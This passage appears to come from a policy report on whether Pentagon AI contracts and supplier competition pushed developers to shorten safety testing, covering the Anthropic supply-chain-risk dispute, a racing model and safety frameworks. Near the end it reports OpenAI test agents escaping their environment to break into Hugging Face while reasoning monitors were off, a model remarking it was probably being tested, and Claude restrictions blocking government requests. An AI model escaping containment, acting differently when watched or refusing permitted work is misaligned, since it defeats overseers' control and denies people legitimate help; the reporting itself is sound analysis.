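Even if OpenAI is right about the draft, the Pentagon did ask for a model that would rarely refuse requests. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thought "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards", which may be too strong a reading. Developers also try to reduce refusals in their public models, because a chatbot that turns down harmless requests is less useful, and someone who writes about missiles all day would constantly run into such refusals. A model can refuse few legitimate requests while filters around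 it still block others. But the Pentagon's wording did not limit the low refusal rate to legitimate requests, so the phrase alone can't show whether it wanted a model with safeguards or one with few or none.

OpenAI had addressed the general issue on 28 February, months before the document came out. It ruled out "guardrails off" models and models without safety training, and said it would not remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. It also said that other developers had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, but did not name them.

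OpenAI's statement does not rule out training a model to refuse less, since such a model could still have had safety training and run behind OpenAI's filters. Those filters are the more important protection under its deal, because the models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI can monitor use and update the filters itself. The June 2026 memorandum could make those updates harder if the Pentagon decides that changing a filter counts as modifying the system without approval.

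If OpenAI did build a model that refuses less, that would at first add work to the schedule, since the company would have another model to train and test. OpenAI could train and test that model less carefully without changing the public one.

### What reaches the public product

So far, defense work seems to have shaped separate military versions of the models much more than the general releases. No public evidence shows that a feature developed for the Pentagon later appeared in an ordinary release of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. The agent features on GenAI.mil reached commercial customers first and the military later.

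Companies have practical reasons to keep military versions separate from their public models. OpenAI promised in February 2026 that data on GenAI.mil would stay in the government environment and that it would not use the data to train or improve its public models. Anthropic planned prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data, and a company could hardly release those to the public, because a model can repeat pieces of its training data. Some of the changes would also have little use elsewhere, because few private customers need a chatbot that will handle classified documents.

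Ideas from military work can reach public models more easily than data can. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to be better at interpreting cybersecurity data, a skill that banks and software companies also want. An engineer who found a good way to teach this skill for an intelligence agency could use the same method on the next public Claude. OpenAI's promise does not cover what its staff learn from working with military users, and outsiders would have trouble detecting the effect on public models.

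A separate military version could also slow the public product by taking up engineers' time. Work on ChatGPT Mil lasted from February to August 2026 and may have left the people who test public models with less time to do so. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has said how many people worked on it.

The best-known example of government work that did reach a public model is a safeguard. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. It had built the filter with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and was already using it on ordinary Claude conversations.

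## Competition between suppliers and the cost of refusing

A buyer with several suppliers can pressure any one of them by giving its work to another. In early 2026 the Pentagon did this to Anthropic, which had refused to allow two military uses of its models. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. OpenAI negotiated a contract for classified networks in three days and had to amend it the following week. OpenAI rushed the contract, but the public record of the dispute does not show that any developer released a model sooner, or tested it less, to please the Pentagon.

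### How the Pentagon can replace a supplier

For most of 2025, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Emil Michael now calls that dependence a mistake, and says it would have been one even without the quarrel. Vincent reported that in September 2026 Michael asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model had fallen behind its rivals. Michael said the lead changes every month, perhaps every week, so he wants several models in place. Military users can then compare them, and he said users of the Maven targeting platform had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT and Claude.

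Some contractors already avoid depending on a single model supplier. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin did so for all of its work and therefore expected little trouble from losing Claude, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

A supplier's revenue can depend on how much agency staff use its models. Under the offer OpenAI made to governments in September 2026, agencies pay only for usage, with no license fee. If an agency's staff shift to Gemini, OpenAI earns less even if the agency keeps its contract. The Pentagon also counts GenAI.mil's users closely, though it is less clear how much those counts affect each supplier's funding.

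Paying by usage gives a developer a reason to hurry, but probably a small one. If the Pentagon spent $50 million a year on usage, and a supplier's share fell from 40 to 30 percent for the three weeks its next model was late, the supplier would lose about $290,000 in revenue. It would lose much more if the users never came back, but many would return in a market where the lead changes monthly. Installation delays also weaken this incentive. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil eight weeks after its public release, so an extra week of testing would have made little difference to military users.

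Losing the whole account is a much bigger threat, and a supplier can bring that on by refusing a condition.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of how competition can push developers to take risks. It appeared as an Oxford technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed.

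In this model, n teams race to build AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

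How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case s is capped at 1. The first formula shows why more teams can make the race more dangerous. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds danger only if that team wins, which happens one time in n. So a team with more rivals has less to lose by cutting safety.

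Working the formulas through for μ = 2 and e = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 4 | 50 percent | 60 percent | 61 percent |
| 8 | 75 percent | 78 percent | 78 percent |

More information makes the race riskier here. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close by has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. With other values the last two columns can swap order, but the race is always safest when teams know nothing. An extra team can make a disaster slightly less likely when enmity is low and teams know only their own capability, because the winner will probably be more capable and can take more precautions.

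In this model, a contract with several suppliers would hardly raise n, since the four developers were already competing for commercial customers. It could lower e, because a developer that comes second still gets some of the work and can try again with its next model. In the four-team race where nobody knows any capability, halving e to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero. But side-by-side comparisons by military users could also show each developer where it stands, which would raise the risk.

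The Pentagon could also reduce the penalty for caution. In the model, caution always reduces a team's lead. If the Pentagon refused to buy AI systems without good test evidence, a developer could lose the sale by testing too little. Neither of Hegseth's two primary criteria for buying AI systems, speed of delivery and "objectivity", requires such evidence.

This is a model, not evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. It assumes a single race with one winner, while the real companies release AI systems every few months and share the market. It also leaves out developers that build a system carefully and then refuse to let a customer use it in certain ways, which was the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

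### The "any lawful use" demand

An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon use a model for every legal purpose, without further limits set by the developer. (The documents also say "all lawful uses" and "all lawful purposes".) In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic had faced the demand earlier. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept the clause, which would also cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors.

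The restrictions were already looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. It also said Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail.

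The second reason is the most relevant to testing. Anthropic had tested its model, concluded it wasn't ready for a task, and told the customer. If the Pentagon punishes a supplier for saying this, other suppliers may withhold such findings or avoid looking for them. But Anthropic was refusing a use of models it had already released, and the Pentagon did not ask it to release anything sooner.

The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude on its classified networks and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

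### The deadline and the label

Amodei and other Anthropic staff met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", or he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

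The two threats contradicted each other, as Lin later pointed out, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Both gave Anthropic a strong reason not to refuse.

On 26 February Amodei refused publicly, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the label on X and barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

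Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. Congress created the supply chain risk label so that the Pentagon could keep out equipment that an adversary might sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reports that using the label on an American company would be unprecedented. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

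The ban soon turned out to be narrower than the one in Hegseth's post. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The department said they could even use Claude under an ordinary license to write software for a Pentagon system, unless the Pentagon told them otherwise.

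### OpenAI's three-day contract

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026) that negotiations had begun only two days earlier. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed".

OpenAI accepted the language that Anthropic had refused. Its contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI set its own limits against using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It planned to enforce these limits through its cloud filters and cleared staff, rather than relying mainly on written prohibitions.

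The contract was hastily worded, and on 2 March, three days after signing it, OpenAI announced extra terms. The Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use it. If Mowshowitz's sources are right, bulk data on Americans was the last unresolved point between the Pentagon and Anthropic, so OpenAI may have won something close to what Anthropic had failed to get a few days earlier.

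Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, described how a determined Pentagon lawyer could get around the new wording too. American surveillance law defines "surveillance" narrowly, as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could say that searching purchased location records doesn't count. Carson still thought the new wording was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith.

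Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in early March over the deal. She said the company had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails. She objected to how OpenAI made the decision, and did not say that it had cut short the testing of a model.

OpenAI says it held back from classified work until its safeguards were ready. If so, the timing is less worrying, because the dispute was only the occasion for signing. A less charitable reading is that OpenAI decided its safeguards were good enough when its main rival for the work was about to lose it. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and said publicly that Anthropic should not get the label.

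None of this shows haste in releasing or testing models. OpenAI signed for models it already had, and Mowshowitz noted in early March that the models weren't yet ready to run on classified networks. Signing in a hurry could still lead to rushed work later if engineers had to meet a poorly planned delivery date. The public terms of the February agreement don't include such a date.

### Replacing Claude

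On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. An analyst cited in Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* predicted that removing Claude would be "painful", because the military had used it in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

The Pentagon needed replacements for Anthropic, and found them in May through agreements with eight companies for classified networks. Only three of the eight, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI), hold prototype agreements from 2025. The others mostly supply cloud computing, chips or other companies' models, though the startup Reflection AI builds its own open models. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) cites a Pentagon statement that the companies' technology was for "lawful operational use". Nine weeks after Anthropic's refusal, the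 Pentagon had several suppliers on roughly the terms it wanted.

By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude. On 10 September Michael said about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved, and he expected to finish by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. The Pentagon slightly missed its own deadline, but it took only about six and a half months to replace a supplier it had relied on for its most sensitive work.

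That is fast enough to worry any supplier, but the Pentagon has treated unwilling suppliers very differently from slow ones. ChatGPT and Grok both reached GenAI.mil late and kept their places, while Anthropic had a working model and lost its place over two contract conditions. This suggests that developers should worry much more about refusing terms than about taking another month to test.

A strong new model can also repair a company's relationship with the government. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban. It had briefed senior officials first and later gave government agencies access. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Michael said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security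 moment". Trump said the company was "shaping up".

This is some evidence that the government rewards developers for being ahead, which in principle gives them a reason to hurry. But Anthropic won that attention by giving a restricted model to selected partners, so it didn't need a public release.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its executives gave the courts estimates of the financial harm. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone was at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. If many customers read the ban as broadly as possible, Rao said, the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars" that year.

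If the first figure is right and hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake in one year, most of that money must have come from outside Anthropic's prototype agreement, for example from contractors that build Claude into their own products. At $300 million a year, defense work would bring in about $0.8 million a day, three times what the agreement would pay at its full ceiling.

The California court's order gives more detail:

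- Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon if the full ban stood.
- More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to ask about the ban, many of them alarmed.
- One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

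In March Anthropic's sales were running at almost $20 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Government. Losing hundreds of millions in sales would be a drop of between 1 and 5 percent, and even losing $2 billion would be a drop of 10 percent. But these losses were forecasts that Anthropic made to persuade judges to act quickly, and it played down the effect when talking to customers that same week.

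Later results suggest that the customers' version was more accurate, at least while a court was blocking the broadest part of the ban. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached about $81 billion by the end of October. It might have been higher without the label, which the company still says has cost it billions, but rapid growth elsewhere has hidden the loss.

In the simple model of testing time, a developer shortens testing only if its losses grow with each day of delay. A supplier that refuses a clause loses the business whether it releases its next AI system early or late, so that loss, however large, wouldn't shorten testing in this model. The label could still speed up a release indirectly, if a developer that had lost government customers hurried out a system to win commercial ones.

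### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight it in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defense procurement law, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: court blocks the label and the wider bans | 8 April: court leaves the label in force |
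| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2 to 1 |
| What came next | The government's appeal was pending in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. Her ruling also struck down Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. She found no evidence that Anthropic could secretly alter or switch off Claude during an operation, as the government had said it might. Once a model is installed on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it. The court refused to suspend the ruling for even seven days (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter,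 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

The judges in Washington saw the dispute differently. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that in April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a war. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during an operation.

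According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the example the government cited in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The restrictions Anthropic fought for in the contract were a separate matter, because it couldn't enforce them technically.

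Both sides agree that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and this matters more for other suppliers than the label does. Anthropic wrote in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors and negotiate their terms. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to pick another supplier, as Weinger (2026) noted in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The courts are deciding only how much further the Pentagon may go in punishing a developer, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the Pentagon able to drop any developer that refuses the "any lawful use" clause.

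The Washington label is still in force. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic told the full court that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November, the court had not said whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because the same court had reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

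## Developers' safety testing before public release

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in a dispute over how the military could use Claude, and the length of its safety tests was not part of that dispute. Still, insiders and outside testers have complained since at least early 2025 that models get too little testing, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened some of their safety commitments. The people involved mostly blamed the pace of launches and the fear of falling behind rivals. None publicly blamed a defense contract, though anyone who has signed one has a reason not to.

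### What the safety frameworks require

Under their safety frameworks, developers are supposed to add safeguards when tests show that a model is coming too close to having a dangerous ability.

| Developer | Framework | What counts as a tripwire | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 version | Help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by the AI itself, automated AI research | A published risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model; a delay only in certain situations |
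| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | "High" or "critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI research | An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough; development stops at the critical level |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons and hacking | Early-warning tests, and a safety review before launch once a model reaches a level |
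| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 version | Answers to forbidden questions about weapons; dishonesty | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions and lies less than half the time on a test of honesty |

None of the four developers has a separate testing rule for military versions. xAI comes closest, as it has said it might give government agencies fuller versions of Grok than the public gets.

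Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) might not require the company to report on its military models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. Claude Gov arguably falls into neither group, because only government customers outside the company can use it. Anthropic can include other models voluntarily, and it can redact details to comply with national security restrictions if it discloses that it has done so. Readers of a Risk Report therefore can't count on learning how Claude Gov did in its tests.

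Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from its filters for trusted users. In 2024 the company decided that access controls and monitoring were enough for sufficiently trusted users, without the intensive adversarial testing it required for general access. This is reasonable for a vetted biologist whose conversations Anthropic can check. But Anthropic could not see how anyone was using Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon would have had to do the monitoring itself.

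OpenAI has two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and the newer "Frontier Governance Framework" of May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report on OpenAI's restructuring by lawyers from Encode AI and from the group that helped The Intercept with its lawsuit, compares them. Under the older framework, OpenAI works with third parties on tests, while under the newer one it "may" ask for outside input. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it gives to outsiders. Only the newer one has legal force, because California can penalize a company that breaks the framework it publishes under the state's AI safety law.

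The lawyers think this casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to whatever the newer framework leaves out. But a narrower legal document doesn't cancel the broader one, and any company's lawyers would advise it to promise a regulator as little as possible. OpenAI wrote the newer framework for Californian and European rules, so legal exposure explains the omissions better than defense work does.

OpenAI promised to review its broader framework at least once a year, but as of September 2026 had not updated it since April 2025. The company was supposed to add safeguards for the critical level before any model reached it. Instead, it designated a model called Astra as critical for hacking without having listed those safeguards, and had to work out precautions as it went. OpenAI announced in August that it would update the framework and slow some of its training in the meantime.

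### How long testing takes

The best-known evidence that safety testing has become shorter predates the Pentagon awards. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote the same month that it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time".

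The Financial Times attributed the change to pressure to release quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI received its Pentagon award two months later. It already had one defense partner, the weapons maker Anduril, but nobody in the report mentioned that partnership as a cause.

Short tests were still common in 2026. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January and released the model on 5 February. The model's output so often included remarks about probably being in a test that Apollo thought it would learn little without many more experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic still had its Pentagon business at the time, though the two were in a dispute over it, but Apollo's roughly twelve days with the model were not much different from what some testers got at OpenAI before any of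 the awards.

Developers seldom publish how long each round of tests took, so public data cannot show whether testing times fell in the summer of 2025. Time alone can also be a poor measure of how well a model was tested. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between some of its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

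The most informative tests now take longer than the time between new models. Anthropic (2026), explaining the February revision of its policy, wrote that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that a model would help someone in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished.

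Suppose such a trial takes six months and each day of delay costs the developer $50 million, as in the earlier model of testing time. Waiting for the trial would then cost $9 billion. Losing six months of Pentagon revenue, even at the contract's full ceiling, would add about $49 million, or half of one percent. Nearly all the pressure not to wait would therefore come from ordinary customers and rivals.

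OpenAI's worst testing failure of 2026 had more to do with carelessness than with too little testing time. While OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of unreleased models, AI agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and restarted the hacking tests three days later. The software that should have monitored the models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

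OpenAI was days away from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, which is enough to explain the hurried three-day restart. Neither the company nor its critics have suggested that the Pentagon was waiting for the results.

There is also evidence that safety review has delayed releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of its nonprofit parent's board, can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. He gave few details about which models were involved or why, so his testimony doesn't show whether the delays were related to defense work.

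### Grok 4's missing report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. CDAO announced xAI's award five days later. The model card, xAI's version of the report, came out on 20 August, 42 days after the release.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, safety researchers at rival companies, criticized the launch of Grok 4, which Marks called "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Outsiders could not verify this, but if it is true, xAI did the tests without reporting them.

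Neither xAI nor these critics named defense work or commercial rivalry as the cause, though xAI was a latecomer trying to catch up with the companies its critics worked for. xAI must have been talking to CDAO while it prepared the launch, so a connection to defense work is possible. But OpenAI won its award in June with models it already had, and there is no sign that CDAO required a new Grok model before signing.

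The award shows more clearly that xAI could win the contract without a safety report. It may even have encouraged xAI to produce the report, since a supplier under criticism has a reason to fix problems for a new customer. A more likely reason is that xAI agreed at the end of July 2025 to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, which calls for this kind of documentation.

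### Anthropic's February revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has the most suggestive timing of the episodes that critics cite. It took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum over military use. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the two events in its headline.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic's old policy committed it to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next danger level, whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits Anthropic to meeting the industry-wide standard alone.

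In two situations, Anthropic now promises to delay models that could replace its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong case for its safety. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. When competitors without strong safeguards are close behind, it has no fixed duty to wait, though it says it would strongly consider pausing.

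Anthropic promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is close to the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader that knows its rivals' abilities takes precautions only in proportion to its lead.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its danger levels had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not persuade others to act; the political climate had turned against regulation; and a single company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND study, which concluded that protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

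These reasons do not include the Pentagon dispute, which an Anthropic spokeswoman said was unrelated. They do include rivalry, although the company resists calling it that. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that the company had acted out of concern for safety, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei had been blunter on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where, Fortune (2026) reported, he spoke of "commercial pressure" and said that Anthropic's strict measures had made it harder to compete with less careful companies. A CNN report carried by CP24 (2026) also mentioned a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to sell AI tools to businesses.

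The denial is mostly credible. Anthropic published the policy with a safety roadmap and its first Risk Report, which would have taken more than an afternoon to write. The change also gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. A company trying to appease the Pentagon would have started with its limits on military use.

However, the dispute had been going on since the fall of 2025, so Anthropic's staff could have had it in mind while they wrote. The political climate they complained of includes Hegseth's January memo. That pressure would come from the government as a whole and would also reach developers with no defense contract.

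The revision also added to the company's safety work. Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports, shares the full versions with at least 200 employees, and must get outside review in certain cases. Its board and an independent trust must both approve if its case for releasing a model depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models are just as dangerous. The main loss is the promise to stop, which was the part most likely to lengthen testing in a close race.

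### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major models. He oversaw the reports for twelve launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic.

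Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture, writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI finds problems by releasing models and fixing what goes wrong, and Robinson argued that this guarantees failures, which grow as the models do. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping planes or reactors safe.

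Khlaaf and Myers West had made a similar complaint about the industry's neglect of safety engineering, but they were writing about military AI. Accounts of Robinson's essay do not mention defense work. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) described the essay as criticizing a fast-paced culture focused on rapid development. Robinson did not single out a rival, but a company releasing products that quickly is presumably competing with others.

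Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He also promised better security for its tests, more work with outside evaluators, and earlier detection of worrying behavior. There was some evidence for the first claim, since OpenAI had shelved a launch that same week after the model failed the company's safety tests. But Robinson argued that he and his colleagues were so busy that they rarely had time to consider big changes, let alone make them, and holding back one model doesn't give people that time.

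Altman also said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. The company's plan to sell shares to the public may be another source of pressure. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other groups as it prepared for the sale. According to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety.

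### Government tests before release

The US government asks developers for speed, but it also adds tests, mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

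Defense ties may have encouraged some developers to accept government testing. The CDAO awards can't have had much influence on OpenAI and Anthropic, which had accepted testing ten months earlier. Google, Microsoft and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks in the same month they accepted testing. A company that wants to sell to classified users has little reason to refuse a government examination, and may even welcome one. But Anthropic had announced Mythos a few weeks earlier, and the model's skill at hacking would have made officials want to examine every developer's models whether or not the Pentagon was buying them.

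The Pentagon takes part in some of this testing. In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute set up a task force to test models for national security risks. Its founding members included the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which later bought the models. If the task force shares its results with CDAO's buyers, developers have a reason to do well on the tests.

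An AI company can't easily judge whether its model reveals too much about nuclear weapons, because much of the information needed to check the model's answers is classified. Anthropic developed its filter for dangerous nuclear conversations in response to this problem. From April 2024, the company let the National Nuclear Security Administration test Claude in a top-secret setting. This national security relationship clearly added safety testing, but the agency is not part of the Pentagon, and the work began more than a year before the CDAO award.

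The executive order of 2 June 2026 widened pre-release review, but that review is voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could decline. A company that sells to the government would find declining awkward, so a defense contract might lengthen testing. Officials' worries about hacking delayed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 that summer. OpenAI had several Pentagon agreements, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have waited without them.

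Anthropic's case suggests that a developer might cooperate with officials even without defense contracts at stake. Anthropic cooperated over Mythos when it had no Pentagon business left to protect. It still had a court case to win and a reputation to repair, though, so it had other reasons to care about its relations with the government.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

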